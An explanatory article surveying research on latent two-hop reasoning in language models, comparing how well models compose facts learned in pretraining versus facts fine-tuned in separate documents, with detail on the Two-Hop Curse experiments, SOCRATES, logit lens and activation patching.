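# Whether language models can compose facts learned by fine-tuning, and why shared training documents matter

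## What does it mean for a language model to compose two facts?

A language model composes two facts when it combines them to answer a question that can't be answered from either one alone. A person who knows that John Lennon performed the song "Imagine", and that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono, can name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" even if they have never seen that question before. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may state both facts correctly and still get the combined question wrong when it has to answer immediately. How often this happens depends heavily on where the model learned the facts. Models hardly ever combine two new facts learned from separate fine-tuning documents.

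### How a model learns and computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. For a document made of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers this quantity, the loss:

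L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

During training, a language model predicts each token from the text before it in the same document, which is one continuous piece of text. Suppose one document states that Russ is married to Hay and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Training then raises the probability of "Showing" after text about Hay, but that text never mentions Russ.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of general text, where a well-known fact appears many times, in different wordings and alongside many other facts. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, more selective set of texts, and researchers use it to give a model facts it did not have before.

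Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and the 70B version has 80. A hidden state is the model's vector for one token at one layer. Each layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention brings in information from the hidden states of earlier positions, and the MLP block then transforms the state at each position separately. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), previous research suggests that models store facts mostly in the MLP blocks of a few neighbouring layers. After the last layer, unembedding converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

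A language model generates one token each time it runs through its layers. It appends that token to the text and runs again from the first layer. Within a single run, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and each layer runs only once.

### A two-hop question

Researchers usually write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. "Imagine" gives two:

- (Imagine, performer, John Lennon)
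- (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono)

The object of the first triplet is the subject of the second, so the two form a chain. "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" is a two-hop question. The first hop leads from the song to Lennon, and the second leads from Lennon to Ono. Lennon, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) describes the task as computing g(f(x)), where x is the song, f finds the performer, g finds the spouse, and f(x) is the bridge entity.

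When a model is allowed to reason in writing, which is called chain of thought, it produces something like "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono". Once it has written "John Lennon", it only has to look up one fact, his spouse, because its next run starts at the lowest layer with the name among its inputs.

A model told to answer directly can't write out the intermediate step. Asked who is married to the performer of "Imagine", it has to begin its answer with "Yoko" after a single forward pass. If it gets there by way of Lennon, it can represent Lennon only in a hidden state. This is called latent composition, and it requires the model to store the two facts in the right order. Suppose the layers around the 10th store the fact about Lennon's spouse, and those around the 20th store the fact about who performed "Imagine". By the time the model has identified Lennon,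 the forward pass is already past the layers that link Lennon to Ono. The fact about the performer must therefore be in an earlier layer than the fact about the spouse.

Balesni and colleagues also reason that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order. Since a model may store a fact in more than one place, direct accuracy should then be at least 50%. For separately fine-tuned facts it is far lower, so layer order cannot be the only obstacle.

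### Finding the bridge entity inside the model

Whether a model passes through the bridge at all is an empirical question, and two methods do most of the work in answering it.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding step directly to a hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranking of tokens. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, where "France" ranks first and "Paris" third for the hidden state of "Tower" at layer 20. To look for the bridge in a two-hop question, one checks whether "Lennon" ranks high at the last token of "the performer of Imagine".

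A high rank in these readings means that the unembedding step can pick up the information, but it does not show that later layers use it. Later layers may also use information that does not appear among the top tokens. The readings are also biased on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a systematic bias towards certain vocabulary items in GPT-Neo-2.7B that lasts almost to the final layer.

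Activation patching tests whether a model uses information in its activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some of a model's internal activations with ones saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. It is also called "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention". In the standard demonstration, the model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing one hidden state with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to Paris, that state was sufficient to produce the difference between the two answers. If the answer stays Rome, the relevant information was elsewhere.

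Patching can show where the second hop of a two-hop question takes in the bridge entity. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) took the hidden state of the last token in the first-hop description and replaced it, one layer at a time, with the same model's hidden state for the true bridge entity in a neutral sentence.

These methods give some evidence that models perform the two hops in sequence. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used Patchscopes, a method related to patching that inserts a hidden state into a second prompt so that the model describes in words what the state encodes. On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 9 on average, and the final answer between layers 13 and 14. On questions it got wrong, the bridge appeared about three layers later, but this delay did not occur in every model. Even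 on correct answers, the method found the bridge at the end of the first hop in only 46% of cases.

Biran and colleagues then copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones, which in effect gives the model a second pass. For up to 66% of the failed questions, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This is good evidence that some failures happen because the model finds the bridge too late, but much weaker evidence about how many a practical method could fix, since a single working pair was enough for a question to count.

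Models don't always follow this sequence either. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model showed a clear trace of the bridge when giving the Spanish word for a word's antonym, but none when giving the birth year of a film's director, although it got answers right in both tasks. The order can also reverse in longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the bridge came first in two-hop questions, but in four-hop questions the final answer could be readable in Llama 3 8B at an earlier layer than the first bridge.

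### What a sound test requires

A wrong answer to a two-hop question shows a failure to compose only if the model can recall both facts. Ofir Press and colleagues built this condition into a measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023), where they tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic matter. The compositionality gap is the share of questions that a model gets wrong although it answers both single-fact questions correctly. Reported as a rate among the questions whose single facts are both right, it is

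gap = 1 − P(two-hop answer correct | both single facts correct)

If a model recalls both facts for 60 questions but answers only 40 of those correctly in two-hop form, the gap is one third. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on later models. In the Llama 3 family, the gap shrank from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which was released the following year and generates reasoning tokens before it answers.

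One correct answer to each single-fact question is fairly weak evidence of recall, since a model may recall a fact when the question is worded one way but not another. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore required consistent answers across several paraphrases of every fact, as well as a correct answer to each sub-question. This stricter rule excluded 15% to 44% of the cases that would have passed the usual check. Three models without post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant) had fewer than five cases left at any chain length. Their errors were mostly failures of recall, so counting them as failures of composition would have been a mistake.

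A model can also learn a fact in one direction without being able to recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short documents that each stated one invented fact, for instance that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. When the description came before the name in training, the largest model could produce the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. The reversal curse is this failure of a model trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A". It disappears when the fact is stated in the prompt, and Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced it by also training on text in reversed word order with the names left intact. A two-hop question must therefore use each fact in the direction in which the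 model learned it, or the reversal curse will be mistaken for a failure to compose.

Right answers need as much scrutiny as wrong ones. The first check is whether the model does better than guessing, and the accuracy of guessing must be calculated for each test. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a two-hop task about birth years in which a random pick among three people is right 33.3% of the time; with two people, it would be right 50% of the time. In fine-tuning experiments the accuracy of guessing is less obvious. A model may learn which cities exist in an invented world and favour all of them, without learning who was born where. Balesni and colleagues therefore shuffle the correct answers among the questions and compute the loss on the shuffled set. If the true answers are no more probable than the shuffled ones, the model has learned only what kind of answer to give. Loss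 is also more sensitive than accuracy here, because it can show that the correct answer has become more probable even when another answer is still ranked first.

The other danger is that the model takes a shortcut, reaching the right answer without using the bridge entity. The pretraining data may contain a sentence that links "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono, or the model may simply name a famous spouse. Biran and colleagues screened for shortcuts by deleting parts of each question. They dropped this question, for example, if a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or to "The spouse of the performer is". For Llama 3 8B, the screen removed about 13% of some 82,000 questions. The remaining questions may still allow shortcuts, since a model might have memorised an answer that only the full wording triggers, and it is difficult to search an entire pretraining corpus for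 sentences that link the two entities directly.

Researchers invent facts so that a model can't have learned the answer in pretraining. No pretraining text connects Russ to Showing, so a model that answers "Showing" when asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse cannot be repeating something from that text. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions, then paired them at random to avoid conflict or overlap with the pretraining data. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided pretraining entirely by training a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on arbitrary symbols.

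This control makes the experiments less realistic. A model may not store a few hundred invented facts from a short fine-tuning run in the same form as facts that appeared thousands of times in its pretraining data, and a network trained on bare symbols is even less like a commercial system. A failure on synthetic facts might therefore result from how the facts were taught rather than from an inability to compose them.

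### Five ways to supply the two facts

Comparing different sources for the two facts is the way to tell these possibilities apart. There are five cases:

1. **Both facts from pretraining.** The question about "Imagine" is an example. Conditions are natural, but shortcuts are hard to exclude.
2. **Both facts fine-tuned, in separate documents.** One document gives Russ's spouse and another gives Hay's birthplace.
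3. **Both facts fine-tuned, in one document.** The facts and the questions can stay exactly the same as with separate documents, which isolates the effect of co-occurrence.
4. **Both facts in the prompt.** The model needs no training on them and can reach both through attention. Balesni and colleagues mixed in the facts of ten other triplets as distractors.
5. **One fact from each source.** Fine-tuning teaches the model that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and pretraining has already supplied the fact that Martin Odersky created Scala. In this semi-synthetic test no earlier text can have linked Nadia to Odersky, yet the second hop relies on knowledge that the model acquired in the ordinary way.

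## How well do models compose facts that they learned in pretraining?

Models do compose facts from pretraining, but their success rate depends heavily on the type of bridge entity. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) removed questions that a model might answer by a shortcut. Among the remaining questions for which GPT-4o knew both facts, it answered 84.5% correctly when the bridge was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. Any judgment of how well models compose fine-tuned facts depends on which of these figures we use for comparison and how much we trust that the shortcuts were removed.

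### Measuring each hop separately

In an earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for the two hops inside the model. They studied LLaMA-2, Meta's family of open models, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built 45,595 prompts of 52 types from facts in Wikidata, a public database. A typical prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

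For the first hop they applied the logit lens at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded how strongly the hidden state pointed to the singer's name:

recall at layer l = log softmax(norm(hₗ) · W), read off at the first token of "Stevie Wonder"

Here hₗ is the hidden state, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and W is the unembedding matrix. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or the relation to "a plagiarist of", and checked whether recall of Stevie Wonder was higher with the true description. A model that ignored the description would pass this check half the time. At their best layers, the 7-billion-parameter model passed in 71% of cases when the song changed and 63% when the relation changed, and the 70-billion-parameter model passed in 78% and 76%.

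The second hop needed an intervention. Yang and colleagues pushed the hidden state slightly in the direction that raises recall of Stevie Wonder, and checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for the plain question about Stevie Wonder's mother. They scored the closeness of the two outputs as

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

where p₂ and p₁ are the probabilities that the model gives to the next token after the two-hop and the one-hop prompt, and H is the cross-entropy between them. Chance is again 50%. The best layers reached 64%, 65% and 61% in the three models, in order of size. So the larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using him to find the mother.

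Both checks succeeded together in roughly 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. The rate varied widely by question type. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 12 of the 52 types passed both checks more than 64% of the time. (The abstract gives this figure as more than 80%, but the threshold in the results is 0.8 × 0.8.) All three models exceeded that threshold on questions asking for the national anthem of the country led by a given president.

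These percentages measure how often there was a small movement in the right direction, not how often the model answered correctly. They also concern one layer at a time, and a model may spread the computation over several layers, so Yang and colleagues regard the results as a possible lower bound.

Biran and colleagues, who traced some failures to the model finding the bridge too late, also compared right and wrong answers across six models. In LLaMA 2 13B, they could read the bridge at the end of the first-hop description for 49% of the questions the model answered correctly and 48% of those it got wrong. The model seems to have found the bridge about as often in both groups. In LLaMA 2 7B, the share was 56% for correct answers and 41% for wrong ones, so some of that model's failures may well have begun at the first hop.

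Copying later hidden states back into earlier layers also gave mixed results. In all four LLaMA models, this corrected slightly more wrong answers at the last token of the prompt, where the second hop takes place, than at the end of the first-hop description. In the two Pythia models, it corrected more at the end of the first-hop description. The location of the weak point therefore varies between models.

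### Removing the shortcuts

A model may also reach the right answer through a shortcut. Suppose it must name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. Texts about Johansson often mention the United States, so the model could give that answer without using the year.

Yang and colleagues checked how often the training text offers a shortcut of this kind. They took the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used to measure the compositionality gap and searched Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, for documents that mention both the celebrity and the answer. They found at least one such document for 85% of the questions, and for every question about the capital of a celebrity's country. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence of composition, although co-occurrence doesn't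 prove that a model used the shortcut.

The SOCRATES dataset (for "shortcut-free latent reasoning") starts from pairs of well-known facts that writers rarely combine, such as a person's birth year and that year's Nobel laureate in chemistry. It excludes questions with an obvious indirect link, for instance when the Olympics took place in the person's own country. It also excludes people and universities whose country GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku could guess from the name alone, since a name like "University of Washington" reveals the country, which is the first hop. About 100,000 questions remain.

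The next filter, which was the main one, dropped a question if any known name of the first entity appeared in the same document as any known name of the answer. Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so Yang and colleagues searched six public training corpora instead, about 4.8 billion distinct documents in all. About 32,000 questions remained. The researchers then thinned out the very numerous questions about years, which left 7,232.

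They removed further questions separately for each model. If the model still gave the right answer when the prompt said only "the person" in place of the name, the question was guessable and did not count. Nor did an answer count if the model had written out the bridge first or listed several candidates. What remains defines latent composability:

latent composability = P(two-hop answer correct | both single facts correct, answer not guessable, bridge not written out)

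This is one minus the compositionality gap, measured on the cleaned set. Yang and colleagues tested 41 models, and two did best:

| Model | All questions | Country as bridge | Year as bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall figures are close to those for years because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as their bridge, while only 166 have a country. If the proportions were reversed, the same models would have looked very capable of latent reasoning, so one can learn little from an average over a two-hop dataset without knowing which kinds of bridge it contains.

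When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it composed 92.8% of the facts it knew, and the kind of bridge mattered much less. Asking for silent reasoning was no substitute, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 6.1% when told to think step by step internally and use the birth year. When it reasoned in writing and still failed, it had written the wrong bridge in 96% of cases.

To measure the effect of the filtering, Yang and colleagues also built a second dataset with nearly the same mix of question types but no protection against shortcuts. Average latent composability across the models was about three times as high on this dataset as on the filtered one.

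### Why countries and not years?

Part of the difference is visible inside the model. In Mistral 7B, a small open model, Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes to read the bridge from the hidden states at the end of the first-hop description. They recovered countries more often than years, even though the model could state both facts needed for each question. If the model doesn't form a clear representation of "1984", it can't use that year to look up the second fact.

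That doesn't explain why the model represents the country and not the year. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined, so a model gets practice composing them. They base this on fine-tuning studies in which exposure to combined facts improved two-hop answers, but they call it an untested hypothesis. They also mention a proof by Peng and colleagues that composition becomes harder when a relation has many possible values, though it covers only single-layer transformers.

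The practice hypothesis is compatible with SOCRATES's filter, which excludes documents that mention, say, both Natalie Portman and the title of the Israeli national anthem. The filter keeps the many documents that mention another Israeli and the anthem, or that discuss a country's people, universities and symbols on one page. A model could learn from these to get from a person to a national anthem through the person's country, and then do the same for someone whom no document connects with the anthem. That would still be composition, since the model would have to retrieve Portman's country of birth.

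### Results on later models

The models in SOCRATES date from 2024 or earlier. Balesni and colleagues tested somewhat later models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, on real facts. They report testing 19 models, although their list of versions has 18 entries. They left out reasoning models because it isn't always possible to stop them from writing a chain of thought. Each model answered 1,500 random questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset, first when told to reply with a single noun phrase and then when told to reason step by step. GPT-4o graded the replies, and the results include only questions for which the model knew both facts.

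All the models did worse without chain of thought, though the gap may be narrowing as models get larger. The breakdown by type of question resembles that in SOCRATES. Many models got no direct answers right in most categories, while with chain of thought most models got some answers right in at least half of the categories. The Qwen 2.5 models were the exception. Some of the zeros may be due to small samples, because the 1,500 questions are spread over many categories and the rarer ones have few questions.

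Balesni and colleagues filtered out questions that a model could answer from a shortened version of the question, but they did not search any corpus for documents containing both the first entity and the answer. They accept that their models may have memorised some of the answers, so they turned to invented facts.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to make memorisation unlikely by choosing combinations that nobody would write about. In *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent (No-CoT) Reasoning on Natural Facts* (2026), one question concerns the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Such questions chain together facts that models already know, and a longer chain simply adds more of them. The scores rose steeply from older to newer models:

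| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions every model was at or near chance.

The bridge is a number in both the Tesla question and the year questions, on which GPT-4o scored 5.7%. The two tests use different questions and scoring, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, a score of 60% makes it hard to argue that models in general can't compose facts through a number, and the models' limited capability may partly explain the weakness that SOCRATES found in 2024.

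However, the scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 come from prompts in which Greenblatt added filler after the question, a count from 1 to 300. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. The filler contains no information about the answer, and the model writes out no reasoning, so this is still latent composition. But the extra tokens give the model more positions at which to compute before it answers. Fine-tuning experiments normally have no filler, so comparisons with them should use the scores without filler.

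Accuracy falls from two hops to three by about as much as it would if each join between facts succeeded independently. With a 60% chance at each join, a model would answer 36% of three-hop questions correctly, close to the 34% that Greenblatt measured. The same calculation predicts about 22% for four hops, but the measured results were near chance. This is possibly because each lookup needs its own layers and a forward pass doesn't have enough of them, which Biran and colleagues suspected was a problem even for two hops. Greenblatt also ran a version with the facts in lookup tables in the prompt, so that the model didn't have to recall them.

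### Two routes in the same model

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that one model can contain mechanisms for both composition and shortcuts, whereas the studies so far treat a right answer as the product of one or the other. They examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using attribution graphs, which trace how the model's internal features contribute to one another and to the output.

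*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes the Anthropic team's graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph led from Dallas to Texas, and then Texas and a "say a capital" feature together led to Austin. Such a graph is a hypothesis about the model's computation, and the team tested these hypotheses by changing the features. When they replaced the values that represented "antonym" with those for "synonym", the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little".

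According to Balesni and colleagues, the same research found shortcut circuits alongside the genuine two-hop circuits. A shortcut between Dallas and Austin is unsurprising, since the two cities must appear together in an enormous number of documents. Finding both kinds of circuit means that a model may use a direct association and still be able to compose the same two facts. There is good reason to discard questions about such pairs, as filters like the one in SOCRATES do, but this leaves mainly obscure pairings, so the scores may understate how often a model composes facts about familiar things. The graphs don't show how large this effect is, because they cover a selection of individual prompts and give no success rate.

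### What the training data can hide

For the comparison with fine-tuning, it matters whether two pretrained facts ever appeared in the same document. The SOCRATES filter was meant to remove shortcuts, but it also helps here. A document that stated both facts would normally name the first entity and the answer, so the search would have found it. The high scores on countries are therefore the best available evidence that a large commercial model can compose two facts it learned from separate documents.

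This evidence is limited because the filter searches a substitute for the real training data and matches names, so it would miss a document that referred to the anthem without giving its title. Yang and colleagues repeated the check for the country questions with Google Search, which by their estimate covers about 400 billion documents, and again removed every question whose first entity and answer appeared together. Latent composability fell by only a relative 3%. That is reassuring, but the search removed so many questions that only five models had at least 30 left to average over.

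Developers may also have trained their models on artificial text generated from databases like Wikidata, which could state the combined facts outright. Yang and colleagues consider this very unlikely because latent composability was so low overall. Their argument is convincing for combinations involving years but weak for those involving countries, where the models succeeded more than four times in five.

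A complete check is possible only when a developer publishes all of the model's training text. OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with its pretraining text in order and 557 snapshots of the model saved during training. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions for which OLMo had at some point learned both facts and did not appear to be guessing, and for which the first entity and the answer never appeared in the same stretch of training text. OLMo answered 13 of them correctly at some stage. In 12 of the 13, the right answer appeared only after the model had learned both single facts, as composition requires.

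Twelve questions are enough to show that ordinary pretraining can produce latent composition without any shared document, but too few to estimate how often it does. Results from a 7-billion-parameter model are also weak evidence about GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro. To test more questions with the same certainty about shared documents, researchers have to control the training data themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did when they trained a small transformer from scratch.

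Another difficulty in using these results as a baseline is that the bridges in SOCRATES are countries, years, cities and universities, while the bridge in the question about Russ's spouse is a person. If models compose facts through people as well as they do through countries, a model that had learned about Russ and Hay in pretraining should usually name Showing at once. If they do it only as well as through years, the model would fail more than nine times in ten even with facts from pretraining, and a failure after fine-tuning would be much less surprising.

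## Can a model compose two facts that it was fine-tuned on in separate documents?

In the main experiment on this question, four models could recall the separate facts and combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than guessing when they had to answer immediately. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught the models invented facts, each in its own document. For example, one document said that Russ is married to Hay, and another said that Hay was born in Showing. The test had 243 questions, and the researchers could also examine the answer probabilities for two of the models.

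### How the experiment worked

The facts come from an invented saga called "Spouses", which has 693 triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. The names are odd because Balesni and colleagues chose words that Llama 3 encodes as a single token, which makes it easy to measure the probability the model assigns to an answer.

Each triplet yields four question-answer pairs. For Russ, one pair asks who he is married to, and another asks where Hay was born. The other two pairs both ask which city Russ's spouse was born in. One has a written-out answer that names Hay before Showing, and the other answers only "Showing". Templates then turn each pair into 30 differently worded versions.

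The researchers used 450 of the triplets to demonstrate two-hop questions and held back the two-hop questions for the other 243:

| Triplets | Single-fact questions | Two-hop, chain of thought | Two-hop, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 demonstrated | Training | Training | Training |
| 243 held out | Training | Test | Test |

This gives 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training pairs. Training on the demonstrated triplets teaches the model the form of a two-hop question and rewards it for finding a general way to answer one. The model could memorise the answers to these questions, but that wouldn't help it with the held-out ones. If Russ is in the held-out group, no training document contains both his name and Showing.

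The test was fairly lenient. Each prompt included 20 worked examples from the training data. For direct answers, the two open models could choose only among cities that were correct for some test question, so they couldn't lose a point by naming a person or writing a whole sentence. A direct answer that mentioned Hay did not count.

The four models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four answered the single-fact questions with high accuracy, and Llama 3 8B got every one right. They also did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning (chain of thought). Without it, all four scored at chance, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy averaged zero over three training runs.

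Balesni and colleagues tested recall with the same questions they had used in training, a weaker check than the paraphrase test that Yu and colleagues proposed. The chain-of-thought results make up for much of this weakness, since they show the models had learned both facts well enough to use them one after the other.

### Why the loss is stronger evidence than the accuracy

If the 243 test questions all have different answers, a random guess is right about 0.4% of the time. A score of zero is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, whereas the loss can show partial success.

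If a model gave the correct city, Showing, a probability of 10% and another city 15%, it would get the question wrong, but its loss would be only about 2.3. A model that had learned only the list of 243 cities, and gave each the same probability, would have a loss of ln 243, or about 5.5. In the plot for Llama 3 8B, the losses run from roughly 5.4 to 6.4, so the correct city typically received a probability between about 1 in 200 and 1 in 600.

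The comparison with shuffled answers gave the same result. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the losses on the true and shuffled answers were nearly identical throughout training. This suggests that the models learned at most which cities exist in the saga, not which one was linked to Russ's spouse.

The average loss would hardly change if a model composed two or three pairs perfectly and none of the others. But the model would then give correct answers for those pairs, and Llama 3 8B gave none. Together, the two measures make it very unlikely that the test missed any composition.

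This stronger evidence covers only the two open models. The researchers couldn't compute the loss on answers of their choice for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so they relied on accuracy for those models. GPT-4o may have ranked the right cities somewhat higher than the wrong ones without ever putting them first.

### Does the mixture of training examples matter?

One possible explanation is that the demonstrations did harm. The training set contained 13,500 direct answers to two-hop questions (450 triplets in 30 wordings), and the model may have memorised them because that was easier than learning to compose facts. To check this, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on two reduced mixtures. One left out the chain-of-thought examples, and the other left out all two-hop questions, leaving only single facts.

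Recall was about as good with each of these reduced mixtures as with the full one, and direct two-hop answers stayed at chance in every case, so the demonstrations neither caused this failure nor reduced it. Accuracy with chain of thought was much lower under both reduced mixtures, which means the model's success at written reasoning depended partly on having seen examples of how to lay out the steps.

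### Storing the facts in the right order

Llama 3 8B answered none of the 243 questions directly. If wrong layer order were the only obstacle, it should still have answered at least half of them, or roughly 120.

However, this calculation assumes the facts are scattered independently across layers. In this dataset, every first hop is a marriage and every second hop is a birthplace, and a model might store all facts of one kind in the same region. If all the birthplaces were in earlier layers than the marriages, or if both were in the same few layers, where the facts are stored could explain a complete failure. The 50% estimate therefore needed experimental support.

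Balesni and colleagues forced the order by training Llama 3 8B in three stages:

1. The model learned the first-hop facts, such as Russ's marriage, while only layers 0 to 12 could change.
2. It learned the second-hop facts, such as Hay's birthplace, while only layers 12 to 24 could change.
3. It trained on the two-hop questions with all layers free to change.

Training a model on one kind of data tends to make it lose what it learned from another (catastrophic forgetting), so the researchers ran through the stages twice. For comparison, they also trained a model in the same stages without freezing any layers.

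Training in stages lowered accuracy on single facts and on written two-hop answers, though both remained above zero. Restricting the layers slightly reduced the loss on direct two-hop answers, but the loss stayed close to chance, and the models still failed to compose the facts.

Recall suffered too, so some questions may have failed only because a fact was missing, which makes this test less clean than the main experiment. But if order had been the only obstacle, the model should have composed the pairs that it still remembered. The test can't show whether the lower layers passed Hay on in a form that the upper layers could use. Balesni and colleagues suspect that they did not, because a representation that is good for producing the word "Hay" may be poor for looking up facts about Hay.

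### Rewarding the model for finding the bridge

The other attempted fix targeted the first hop. In ordinary training on direct answers, the model gets feedback only on the final word, so it gets the same feedback for "Showing" whether it reached the answer through Hay or memorised it. With chain of thought, the name Hay is part of the text, so training also corrects the intermediate step.

Balesni and colleagues tried to supply the missing feedback inside the model by adding a second term to the training loss:

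L = L_LM + c · L_aux

L_LM is the usual loss on the text, and c sets the weight of the extra term L_aux. This term applies to one hidden state, h, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge, here "Russ's spouse". After trying several layers, the researchers settled on layer 10 of Llama 3 8B's 32. They tested two versions:

- **Logit lens:** L_aux = −log p(Hay), where p is the prediction obtained by sending h straight to the output. The best weight was c = 0.01.
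- **Embed lens:** L_aux = −cos(E(Hay), h), where E(Hay) is the vector with which the word "Hay" enters the first layer, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The best weight was c = 0.1.

One version pushes the hidden state towards Hay as an output word, and the other pushes it towards Hay as an input word. Neither improved direct answers to the held-out questions.

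The extra losses help to explain why. The model learned to produce the required hidden states on the training questions, but mostly failed to do so on the held-out questions. There, the logit-lens loss stayed at about 10 or above (0 would be perfect), and the cosine similarity reached only about 0.2 (1 would be perfect). Balesni and colleagues regard both values as close to chance. The model had apparently memorised which vector to produce for each person in the training questions, rather than learning to look up the spouse of anyone it was asked about.

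The experiment shows that rewarding the right hidden state on 450 examples isn't enough to teach a general first hop. On the held-out questions the model hardly ever formed a correct bridge, so the experiment leaves open whether one would trigger the second hop. The losses also did nothing to make later layers use the bridge. Balesni and colleagues suggest a richer objective that would reward the model when its final answer depends on the bridge's hidden state, but that requires second-order gradients, which are difficult to compute when training is spread over many processors.

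These losses were no more successful in later work on knowledge editing, in which training replaces a fact that the model already holds. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* found that neither loss was better than plain fine-tuning.

### Could the failure come from the way the facts were taught?

Perhaps the models needed more than one pass through the training data to learn to compose the facts, although one pass, with each fact in 30 wordings, was enough for them to learn to recall the facts. Balesni and colleagues mention earlier work in which a small transformer learned to compose after 50 passes through its data, but they note that the ability did not carry over to examples outside the range of its training.

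The symbolic experiments by Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect the same here. Their small transformer stayed near chance, even after much longer training, on questions whose second hop had never been part of a two-hop example. Hay's birthplace is such a second hop, because the held-out facts appear in training only on their own. That network is much simpler than a pretrained language model. But in preliminary runs with Llama 3 8B, Balesni and colleagues found that the number of training passes, the learning rate and the use of paraphrases did not explain why the model failed to combine two fine-tuned facts when it could sometimes combine a fine-tuned fact with a pretrained one.

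A related worry is that the models learned templates rather than facts. Balesni and colleagues reply that varied wording leads a model to learn the underlying fact, and they cite the high accuracy with chain of thought as proof. This counters the charge that the models merely memorised sentences. It is less convincing as a defence of the training data in general, because rewording a fact 30 times adds no new information. A reader of these documents would learn only that Hay is married to Russ and was born in Showing, whereas real people and places appear in pretraining text in many different connections. The dataset also covers only one combination of relations, from a spouse to a birthplace.

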